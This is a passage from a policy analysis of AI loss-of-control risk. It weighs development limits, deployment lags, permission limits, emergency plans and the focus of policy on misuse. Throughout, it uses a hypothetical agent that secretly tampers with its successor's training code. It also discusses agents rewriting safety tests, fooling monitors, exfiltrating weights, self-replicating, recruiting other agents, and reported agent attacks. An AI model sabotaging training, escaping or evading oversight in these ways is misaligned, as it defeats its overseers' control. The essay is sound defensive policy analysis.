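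A commenter on Davidmanheim's post argued that a developer could easily game perplexity by worsening a model's score while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate cheating would be trivial, but thought most other plausible measures were easier to game. Perplexity may therefore be a reasonable measure for developers that want to keep an agreement, but other developers would need supervision.

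Developers' scores are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the passage into 1,200 tokens, its loss is 1.0 per token. If the other splits it into 1,600, its loss is 0.75 per token, so it appears much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would be unfair to Anthropic. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and dividing the total loss by words or characters would remove this particular problem.

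The adjustment would not make scores comparable across companies, because each company measures loss on its own private code. An outside body could run every model on one secret set of test text, but the set would lose its value if any developer trained on it. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that scores do not have to be comparable at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company is already informative. A company could use that change to pace itself, but its rivals could not use it to check whether the company is keeping its promise.

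### Verification and holdouts

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on their essay, calls their proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". But a limit that moves when safeguards improve could stop a developer, provided someone other than the developer decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

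OpenAI's leaders have supported outside enforcement elsewhere. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that in September Pachocki wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary. The November essay did not connect these ideas to a perplexity limit.

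Kaplan suggests using evaluators embedded in the companies. Several AI companies committed in September to giving outsiders employee-like access, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this may achieve little if the evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo has an interest here, since it is preparing to do this work itself. For a perplexity limit, evaluators would have to confirm that the company had reported every large model and had not worsened a score on purpose. They would also have to judge whether the company had reached the safety milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read models' chains of thought.

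A company or country outside the agreement could continue development. The nearest thing to a list of members is the signatories of the White House accord of 29 September, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, all of them American. Suppose all the members stopped at a limit while an outsider six months behind continued at its previous pace. After six months the outsider would catch up, and the members would have to persuade it to stop, let it overtake them or abandon the limit. The agreement would still have been useful if the members had reached the safety milestone in those six months, but a commenter on Davidmanheim's post doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

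The same commenter objects that limiting finished models lets a company keep improving its training methods. Capability could then jump if the limit rises or someone steals the methods. Some researchers therefore prefer to limit AI research itself. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, cutting it from 66% to 20% in their example. Each company would log the computing time used by every job, and auditors would check the log. Dean and Larsen accept that companies could cheat their basic method, but estimate that extra measures would keep the error to about 6%.

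A *deployment lag* would bear more directly on the sabotage example. Under a six-month lag, a developer could use a model for AI research only if it was at least six months old or no more capable than models that old. The newest agent could not write its successor's training code. An older agent would do so instead, and reviewers would have a longer record to examine for it. But the lag would not help if the older agent already had the hidden aim. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine a cap's immediate slowdown with a lag's long-term benefits.

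### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter limit, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Supporters of a halt argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. A model's behaviour comes from automated training, so engineers have no lines of code to read and correct when something goes wrong. Under a halt, nobody would have to judge whether a new monitor was good enough to justify the next step. Some people support a halt for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

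The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI systems already in use. The bill relies on precursor traits because nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists. A broad definition of these traits may cover useful products that pose little risk of a loss of control, but under a narrow one, a developer may reach superintelligence before anyone notices.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls pauses in general a "blunder", because progress might resume later from a worse position. Leicht prefers pacing, which means setting the speed of development according to how well institutions can cope, but admits that nobody yet knows what this would involve in practice. A ban is clearer but stops useful work along with dangerous work, while pacing could allow the useful work but depends on difficult judgements about safety.

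The new department would be the natural choice to verify compliance. It would need to find large training runs and enter data centres, much as it would under a compute cap. A US law would bind all six signatories of the White House accord at once, so none would need to volunteer. But it could not by itself stop foreign developers, so a lasting halt would also require agreements with other countries.

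In November Casar described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban could stop the agent in the sabotage example from working on its successor's training code at all. Its effect would depend on how legislators define the term, because AI already writes much of the code at leading developers. They would have to decide whether an agent counts as building AI when an engineer accepts its suggestion.

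### Limits on what a system may reach and do

Apollo Research's framework is designed to limit the harm that capable systems can do, on the assumption that such systems will exist. Stix and colleagues, who also proposed the three degrees of loss of control, argue that nobody understands well enough how a model's capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control, so they focus on three things that the people using a system can decide today.

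The *deployment context* is the system's task and the environment where it works. Stix and colleagues suggest the deployer ask whether the context is high-stakes, as in military work, critical infrastructure and AI research, and whether one failure could spread to connected systems. *Affordances* are the resources the system can access. For each one, the deployer asks whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it. *Permissions* are what the system may do with those resources. The deployer should grant only the permissions the task requires, a principle called *least privilege* in computer security. Stix and colleagues add that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more permissions.

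In the sabotage example, the context is AI research, so the developer should treat it as high-stakes. The affordances include the training code repository, the training data, the tests and the computers that run them. The developer could let the agent read the code and propose changes, but not approve them, start a training run or open the tests. These limits apply at the step where the agent becomes able to change what the successor learns.

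Permission rules cannot completely prevent the agent from tampering with training code, because its job is to write that code. Least privilege removes permissions that a task does not require, but tampering with the code and improving it require the same permission. The developer can limit the opportunity for tampering, for example by barring the agent from the parts of the code that set the successor's goals, but has to rely on review for the rest. Taking the agent off this work would be safer, but the developer would lose most of the benefit.

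Permission limits can do more on the other two pathways. An agent that cannot open the model's weights or send large files out of the company will find it much harder to start an escape, whatever its motive. Once a copy is running elsewhere, the developer's permissions no longer apply to it. At the benefits agency, managers could let the AI system draft decisions but require a trained assessor to make them. Because these permission rules apply to whoever uses the system, they would slow the gradual handover, which the laws for AI developers hardly affect. They would work only if the assessors still judged each case instead of just accepting the draft.

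#### How commercial pressure erodes the limits

Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic incentives to use AI in more complex and important work, with wider affordances and permissions. They think this will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could get enough access that misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control.

The time needed to review an agent's work puts pressure on a company to review less of it. Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes a day and an engineer takes 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six engineers. If a better model doubles the number of changes, the company needs more than twelve. A manager with a deadline may let changes labelled "low risk" through unchecked, then apply that label to more changes, because each exception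 saves money immediately and the added risk is invisible.

Critics of tight permissions can fairly reply that looser ones save time. An agent that waits for approval at every step may be of little use, and a hospital or power company may lose benefits that matter more than a remote risk. Stix and colleagues allow for this by asking deployers to weigh the benefits of reduced oversight against its risks, but the person weighing them usually gains from the speed. One remedy would be to require approval from someone outside the project before anyone widens an agent's permissions, and to set a date when the extra permissions expire.

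### Deriving permission limits from benchmarks

A deployer may have hundreds of permissions to review and not know where to start. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest starting from a model's mistakes. The deployer first gives the model benchmark questions that resemble its real work. For each wrong answer, the deployer lists the affordances and permissions the model would need to carry it out. The deployer then removes those that a wrong answer requires but the correct one does not:

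permissions to restrict = permissions needed for wrong answers − permissions needed for the correct answer

In one example, an intelligence agency uses an AI assistant to handle 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. The assistant should leave out the unmarked lines, suggest markings for them and refer them to a human classifier. It could reveal top-secret information if it used those lines in the summary or silently marked them all as unclassified.

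Working backwards, Pistillo and colleagues remove the assistant's permissions to write markings into the notes and to summarise unmarked lines. The assistant can still suggest markings, so it can do everything the correct answer requires. This blocks all the wrong answers without the agency needing to know why the model would choose them.

This method gives a national security agency a practical starting point, using evidence the agency can produce itself. However, Pistillo and colleagues illustrate it with a single invented question and do not report testing whether the resulting limits prevent harm. They present the method as a complement to threat modelling and acknowledge the usual problems with benchmarks, including poor coverage and models that detect when they are being tested.

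The sabotage example shows two limits of the method. A benchmark question might describe a failing safety test that is holding up a training run. If the agent answers that it would rewrite the test, the developer learns to remove its permission to edit tests. If the agent answers that it would hide a harmful change in the training code, comparing this with the correct answer identifies no permission to remove, because both answers require permission to change that code. An agent that wanted to hide its aim would also answer correctly, so the developer would have no mistake to work from.

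Pistillo and colleagues use only statistically significant wrong answers, so their method can also miss rare mistakes. A model that chooses a disastrous option on average once in 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of never choosing it in a 200-question test. A deployer should therefore also restrict permissions whose misuse would be catastrophic, even if the model has never made the relevant mistake.

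### Emergency plans

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined what governments and developers would need once these limits had failed. They found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers do most of the detection, with little independent checking. Open-source models are even harder to monitor because people can change and run them with little oversight.

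Their recommendations cover detection, escalation and containment, but several would also help prevent an incident. The table separates the recommendations that work only if recovery is possible from the rest.

| Recommendation | Does it depend on recovery still being possible? |
|---|---|
| Agree a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it | Not if the warning comes early; yes if it comes late |
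| Share information and track computing resources | Same |
| Require reports of risks and incidents, and protect whistleblowers | No for near misses; partly for an incident under way |
| Write escalation protocols and practise them | Yes, unless staff act before control is lost |
| Prepare rapid, flexible containment | Yes |
| Secure model weights and build validated safety cases | No |

Containment depends most on how soon the developer detects the problem. Somani and colleagues warn that it may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, and that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. If an escaped agent doubled its number of copies every day, the developer would have two copies to find after one day and 256 after eight. The doubling rate is hypothetical, but OpenAI did take eight days to get an effective alert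 after its agents began attacking Hugging Face in July.

That attack is the best available argument for planning, because people could still stop the agents. "Self-sovereign" agents would be harder to stop. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described them in a personal essay, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). They would earn money and buy their own computing power, so a developer's off switch wouldn't work on them, and an emergency team would need help from banks and cloud companies in several countries.

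Emergency plans are worth having, but they are a poor substitute for prevention. Many losses of control would fall well short of a permanent loss, and a pure malfunction would involve no attempt to avoid detection. Stix and colleagues include emergency plans among their recommendations because they think society will probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually. However, a system capable enough to cause a permanent loss may also be capable enough to avoid detection or disable the response, and a rehearsed plan could even encourage a developer to take more risk.

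Plans also need a trigger. In the sabotage example, the developer could require staff to suspend the successor within an hour if the agent makes any undisclosed change to training code. This rule would sometimes interrupt work because of an honest mistake, but on-call staff would not have to argue about an ambiguous warning at night, as OpenAI's staff in effect had to in June.

An emergency plan would help the benefits agency only while some assessors remained. Once nobody could do the work, switching the system off would stop payments, and the agency would need months or years to train replacements.

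### How each intervention changes the sabotage example

| Intervention | Step it changes | When it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Delays the arrival of an agent able to tamper | The agent is already capable enough, or gains the ability after pretraining |
| Deployment lag or ban on recursive self-improvement | Keeps the newest agent, or any agent, away from training code | The older agent has the aim, or the developer conceals the work |
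| Permission limits | Reduce what the agent can change | The tampering needs only permissions that its job requires |
| Emergency plan | Improves the chance of withdrawing the successor | Nobody discovers the hidden aim |

The invented figures used earlier gave a yearly risk of 0.0006 from this pathway. If a development limit meant that no capable agent existed for half the year, the risk would fall to 0.0003. A permission rule that halved the chance of an attempt would have the same effect, as would an emergency plan that halved the chance of failing to recover. If their effects were independent, all three together would reduce the risk to 0.000075, or about 1 in 13,000.

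An agent that can fool the people and programs that monitor it could defeat both the development limit and the emergency plan. The developer may wrongly conclude that the agent has reached the safety milestone and lift the limit early, and nobody will raise the alarm that starts the emergency plan. Software that denies the agent access to the tests and the training data would still work, because it does not depend on anyone understanding what the agent wants. A developer can put that restriction in place without waiting for its rivals or for Congress.

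## Why policy analysis has dealt more with misuse than with loss of control

Much AI policy starts from a person who wants to cause harm, whereas permission limits restrict what an AI system can do, whoever is using it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, says that risk-based regulation mainly targets foreseeable misuse and safety failures, not misalignment or unexpected autonomous behaviour. Its source for this is a 2021 article that predates the laws and codes now in force. More recent counts support a narrower claim, that AI companies and at least one major government institute have concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks. Governance documents as a whole show no clear preference for covering misuse.

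### What the counts show

The broadest count of the risks covered in policy documents comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which used a language model to classify about 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents from the AGORA archive as it stood in March 2026. Attacks on AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency got the most coverage. The welfare of AI systems, interactions between several AI systems, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm got the least. Misuse and AI systems that pursue their own goals are on neither list, and the initiative's summary gives no figures for them, so the count cannot show which of the two gets more attention.

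It has other limits. Most of the documents are American, many are only proposals, and the language model tended to count risks as covered when the documents barely discussed them. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warns against relying on the result for "governance failure" because the model did not understand the term well enough. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot of the same project, which also ranked governance failure, attacks on AI systems and lack of transparency highest.

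The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents most often mention risks at the deployment and operation stages. Misuse by customers happens at those stages, but loss of control can begin earlier, inside the developer, as in the sabotage example.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) classified 194,955 questions from six widely used AI benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU Code of Practice. None of the questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. There were few on misuse either, with only 31 on offensive hacking and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, together about one question in 4,000. Most of the questions concerned factual accuracy, bias and reliability.

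The study also gives totals for the Code's four main risks, but these are easy to misread. Harmful manipulation appears to have 88% coverage because Prandi and colleagues counted every question on false statements and bias as covering it. Loss of control has 844 questions, or 0.4%, of which 813 concern misalignment. Most of these test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams, which is little evidence of what it would do with access to training code.

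The team left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The six benchmarks it chose are question-and-answer tests, which are a poor way to find out whether an agent would evade a monitor. The study therefore shows that general benchmarks neglect both misuse and loss of control, but not that testers prefer misuse.

The evidence of an imbalance is better for specialised tests. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, calls cybersecurity testing "quite mature" but says tests for loss of control are at an early stage. Vanschoren's only example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time. This measures an ability, not whether an agent would resist correction. However, Vanschoren says tests for manipulation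 are at an early stage too, so cybersecurity testing is ahead, but not misuse testing in general.

The imbalance is clearest in developers' own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the threats that twelve companies' frameworks covered in December 2025. All twelve included some form of misuse. The table sorts the companies by what else their frameworks covered.

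| Coverage beyond misuse | Companies |
|---|---|
| Loss of control or misalignment by name | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
| Only automated AI research, autonomy or self-replication | Amazon, Anthropic, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| None of these as a separate threat | Cohere, G42, Meta, NVIDIA |

The middle row is ambiguous, because a model that automates AI research could lead to a loss of control, help someone misuse AI, or just speed up progress. A list of threats can also understate what a company does. Anthropic's entry, for example, does not include misalignment, although the company published its pilot report on sabotage the same year.

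Companies that do cover loss of control may have few safeguards against it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. They found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", and companies usually described open research questions instead of safeguards. However, the frameworks scored poorly in most areas, with a median score of 18%, and the scores reflect only what companies wrote down, not what they did.

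According to Uuk and colleagues, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses mainly on risks such as weapons and cybersecurity, while South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate. A mandate doesn't show how many staff an institute assigns to each risk. The UK's institute already had people modelling loss of control in 2024.

### How the balance shifted in 2025 and 2026

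Loss of control entered the main legal texts in 2025, through the EU Code, SB 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's framework had separate thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment.

The incidents of summer 2026 then brought loss of control to a much wider audience. The official inquiries, the Sanders–Casar bill and OpenAI's proposal for shared limits all followed within five months of the attack on Hugging Face. The counts above include nothing written after the attack, so they probably understate how much attention loss of control now gets.

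Policymakers now pay attention to loss of control, but they have done less to develop measures against it, and the rules in force still depend on what developers choose to put in their own scenarios and frameworks. Nearly all of the new attention goes to agents that act against instructions, and very little goes to gradual handover. This attention may not last. *Signals in the Noise* cites research suggesting that early interest in AI safety can give way to complacency once governments have taken their first steps.

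### Existing law and a baseline without AI

Misuse fits the institutions that governments already have. Police and prosecutors deal with people who intend harm, export officials control dangerous goods, and security agencies study weapons. An institute that works on AI-assisted attacks can draw on all their expertise. Loss of control fits these institutions less well, since nobody can prosecute a coding agent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may partly reflect how directly a risk matches established regulatory concepts, which would help explain why the US centre concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity.

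Policy analysis has dealt less with loss of control partly because governments lacked an agency with the authority and staff to inspect an AI developer's internal work. The lack of intent cannot fully explain the gap, since governments have long experience with harm that nobody intends. Aviation and nuclear regulators, for example, work mostly on accidents.

Analysts can also compare misuse with what people could do without AI. One biological threshold in OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's equivalent measures how much harm a model would add to a baseline without generative AI. A company can test this by giving one group of people the model and another group ordinary tools. Loss of control has no such baseline, because it can't happen without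 the AI system.

This makes misuse easier to measure, but a company can still set a threshold without a baseline. OpenAI's "critical" level covers new kinds of threat with no ready precedent, and in its framework xAI promises quantitative thresholds for both loss of control and malicious use. The lack of a baseline therefore explains poor estimates of loss of control better than it explains why a company would leave the risk out.

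### Motive and the length of the causal chain

One common explanation, that misuse needs fewer steps, is only partly true. A criminal who wants to attack a power company with AI has to get access to a model, get past its safeguards, find a weakness in the company's network, break in and avoid being stopped. That chain is at least as long as the one in the sabotage example.

The more important difference is the evidence for each step. Criminals have broken into networks many times, and analysts don't need an experiment to show that some people want to. In the sabotage example, the analyst also has to show that an AI agent could have a harmful aim of its own, which is one of the hardest steps to test. Huang and colleagues require motive, capability and evasion together, but in misuse a person can supply the motive and much of the evasion.

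This affects which risks companies feel able to manage. Bengio and colleagues say that company frameworks can be useful for certain risks with a credible pathway to harm. A company that finds the hidden aim implausible may never choose safeguards for the steps that would follow from it.

Motive does not fully explain why loss of control has received less attention. Gradual handover needs no hidden aim, and the steps at the benefits agency are all ordinary management decisions, yet policymakers have paid it even less attention than sabotage. The reason may be that the harm is slow and each step saves someone money.

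Past incidents do not explain the focus on misuse either. The AI Incident Database classifies 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. These categories are rough, since "intentional" includes systems deliberately built to be biased. Also, few of the unintentional incidents would count as loss of control. But if policymakers had followed this record, they would have paid at least as much attention to accidents as to deliberate harm.

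### Who holds the evidence

For loss of control, the developer both creates the risk and holds most of the evidence. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that only companies hold records such as user logs, safety incident reports and the data used to adjust their models. They add that those best placed to notice problems with AI products have financial and reputational reasons to play them down. They found that companies' occasional disclosures about risk dealt almost entirely with malicious use.

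An AI company has an obvious reason to prefer writing about misuse. It can report that it caught criminals abusing its model, but if it reports that the model deceived its staff, it admits a fault in its product.

Some evidence also counts against this explanation. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability and found that companies increasingly concentrated their research on aligning and testing models before deployment. Anthropic has published several analyses of how its own models might sabotage its work. Strauss and colleagues worried instead that companies were neglecting harms from ordinary commercial use, such as bad medical advice. So although their finding about disclosures shows that companies like to talk about criminals, it doesn't show that they avoid studying misalignment.

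The developer's position probably matters more for regulation than for research. Legislators can learn about fraud from its victims, but they have to rely on AI companies to learn what agents do inside those companies. The incidents of 2026 were unusual because other organisations were attacked and could describe what had happened.

### Conflicting definitions and the fear of seeming speculative

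Stix and colleagues argue that without a definition people can act on, officials may raise false alarms over minor events and miss early signs of serious ones. They worry that this could lead more people to dismiss loss of control as remote and speculative. For example, if an official warns Parliament about an AI system that bought the wrong groceries, Parliament may take a later warning about sabotage less seriously.

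Confusion over definitions is a weak explanation for the past neglect of loss of control, though it could plausibly cause problems. The EU and California included loss of control in their rules in 2025, when the definitions still conflicted. The confusion may have done more to make the rules inconsistent than to prevent them.

It is harder to tell whether officials avoided the subject for fear of seeming speculative, because none of these studies asked them why they chose their priorities. Officials did become more willing to discuss loss of control after AI agents attacked real companies, as would be expected if that fear had mattered. But the attacks cannot explain the 2025 rules, which came earlier. Experiments, lobbying and growing concern among researchers may all have contributed to those rules.

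The timing helps somewhat to separate the explanations. Criminal law, the lack of a baseline and the companies' control of evidence changed little between 2024 and 2026, while attention to loss of control grew quickly. These factors may have slowed that growth, but they did not prevent it. The supply of concrete cases changed most. This fits the view that officials had been waiting for evidence, and raises the question of how much evidence they should have required.

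### Whether to demand the same proof for every risk

Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". They argue that a single standard of proof makes a risk with a complex cause look less well supported than one with a simple cause, even if both are equally dangerous.

Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator acts on a risk only if it has a good study of every uncertain step, and that each step independently has a 70% chance of having one. The regulator would then act on a risk with two uncertain steps 49% of the time (0.7²) and on a risk with five 17% of the time (0.7⁵), regardless of how likely or severe either harm is.

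Other things being equal, a harm that requires five events is less likely than one that requires only two of them. The chain rule already accounts for this, so it is a mistake to lower the estimate for the longer chain again just because studies are missing. A lack of evidence should lower the estimate if researchers could easily have tested a step and found nothing, but it should do so very little if the test would have been too dangerous to run.

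Uuk and colleagues also advise regulators to give loss of control attention in proportion to the evidence, without taking resources from better-supported risks. This is in tension with their first argument, because if attention depends on evidence and evidence depends on funding, a neglected risk can stay neglected. They respond by recommending sustained investment in better tests. A regulator could therefore set the research budget according to how much harm a risk might do, and reserve expensive restrictions for steps with better evidence. Some of the research would also help address misuse, since persuasion and self-replication matter there too.

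They still want regulators to analyse misuse and loss of control separately, because misuse comes from outside the system and loss of control from within it, so the two need different safeguards.

### Kapoor and Narayanan on specific harms and control

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are computer scientists known for arguing that AI will affect society much as earlier general technologies did. Their paper *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* proposes organising policy around particular harms and defending against each. They would begin with cyberattacks, which agents can carry out by themselves, and include biological and military risks. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic by nature because it could cause an endless list of harms.

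They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. In their view, extra money will do more good if companies spend it on controlling agents than on aligning them. They recommend research on control for more capable agents, work to turn known techniques into usable tools, and organisational changes so that companies adopt those tools. They think known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face but will not keep up with more capable agents unless companies invest in control.

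Because of the incidents, they now say that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are. They still believe in continuity, the idea that dangerous behaviour becomes visible before it can do serious harm. As evidence, they point out that the agents involved were still bad at hiding what they had done and far from causing a disaster.

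Defending against specific harms has a large practical advantage, which is that nobody has to settle the argument about motives first. A company that secures its network is safer whether the intruder is a criminal, a misused model or an escaped one. The emphasis on control also supports the permission limits in the sabotage example.

Other parts of the argument fit that example less well. Liability requires someone to discover the harm and show what caused it, which would be difficult if the altered code was well hidden. A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. The evidence for continuity has a related weakness, because people are most likely to discover the agents that hide badly. Even visible warnings help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI had several before the attack.

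### Ngo on misuse by autonomous systems

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo based the talk on research done at OpenAI and presented it as a provocation. People currently use AI systems as tools, but as the systems become agents, someone who wants to misuse one will tell it to pursue a goal by itself. Its behaviour may then look just like that of an agent that chose the goal on its own.

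Ngo gives several technical parallels. Monitoring users requires much of the same infrastructure as monitoring AI agents. Finding a backdoor someone has planted in a model is similar to finding an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave, because in both cases particular inputs cause a sudden change in behaviour. A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into doing something forbidden, resembles a hidden message from one AI system that leads another to misbehave.

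Ngo argues that, for governance, a group's size and position matter more than whether a human or an AI leads it. Openly released AI models look dangerous if terrorists are the main biological threat, but they might help defenders if governments are, since governments will have powerful AI anyway. Likewise, a misaligned system on one remote server presents a different problem from the same system running throughout an army. Ngo therefore suggests planning for "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Policymakers would usually not need to know whether a human or an AI was in charge.

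The argument works better for detecting and containing an AI agent that is already acting than for deciding how to respond. In RAND's exercise, the players wanted different responses depending on whether China or a rogue AI was behind the attack. The threat of prison may also deter a person but not an AI agent.

Preventing misuse can also conflict with preventing misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, a model that reliably does what its user wants is safer with an honest user but more dangerous with a malicious one. To reduce the risk of aligned systems being misused, they recommend robustness, control methods and, especially, good governance. A policymaker who treated misuse and misalignment as a single problem could miss this conflict,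 and would also leave out gradual handover, where nobody is trying to seize power.

### Which misuse measures work when nobody intends harm

A measure designed to counter misuse is more likely to work against loss of control if it targets what an AI system does rather than who uses it or what they ask for. The table applies this test to seven measures.

| Measure | Does it work when no person intends harm? | What has to change |
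|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Yes, against the start of an escape | The controls must bind agents inside the company as well as thieves |
| Incident reporting | Yes, if someone notices the incident | The duty must not depend on a culprit or an injury |
| Monitoring for abuse | Largely | It must cover internal agents and their actions |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Partly | Tests must cover autonomous action and the model's inclinations |
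| Withholding a model from the public | Not during internal use | The developer must also limit its own use |
| Screening users | No, except at cloud companies | Cloud companies must recognise an AI customer |
| Refusal training | Mostly no | It must cover requests from other AI agents |

Securing model weights works against both theft and escape, because a copy of the weights is equally dangerous whether a thief or the model itself sends it out. Stelling and colleagues define containment as security against both. Limits on outgoing data and approval by two people can stop either, but background checks on staff can't stop a model from escaping, because it is not an employee and may have legitimate access to the company's systems. Securing the weights also doesn't prevent a model from sabotaging its successor, which can happen without any weights leaving the company.

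**Incident reporting** works because a regulator can learn from an event without knowing who intended it. In cases of misuse, a victim or the police may report what the company doesn't. A loss of control inside a company may have no outside witness, so reporting depends much more on the company detecting it. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe scenarios, people may be unable to detect the incident, trace its cause or recover from it. Reports of near misses are therefore especially valuable.

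Monitoring carries over from misuse to loss of control for the reason Ngo gives, but companies often aim it at customers. A system that looks for suspicious customers would miss an agent working for the company's own engineers. To help in the sabotage example, it would have to examine the agent's reasoning and code changes.

**Capability tests** for misuse also help assess loss of control when they measure what a system can do by itself. Huang and colleagues found that the most advanced models now differ little in hazardous knowledge, but still differ in their ability to act autonomously. A quiz on dangerous chemicals may help assess misuse, but it is of little use for judging whether an agent could escape. A realistic hacking test is more useful for that, although the tester still has to find out whether the agent would use the ability without being asked.

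Withholding a model keeps it from malicious customers, but the developer can still use it to write training code. Withholding it can also make a risk harder to see, because fewer outsiders can study the model.

**User screening** fails because the threat comes from the model rather than the user. In the sabotage example, the user is an engineer with a legitimate job and an honest request, who would pass any check of identity or criminal record. The exception is when an escaped copy of the model tries to rent computers. Screening could help then, because the copy would be the customer.

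Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, so it only helps when the model receives one. The engineer asks the agent to improve some training code, which it should agree to do, and the agent adds the tampering on its own. Refusal training also relies on the cooperation of the system whose aims are in doubt, whereas a permission setting does not. Refusal training could still help when one agent tries to recruit others, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face, because the others receive a request they can refuse, although the agent that starts the attack does not.
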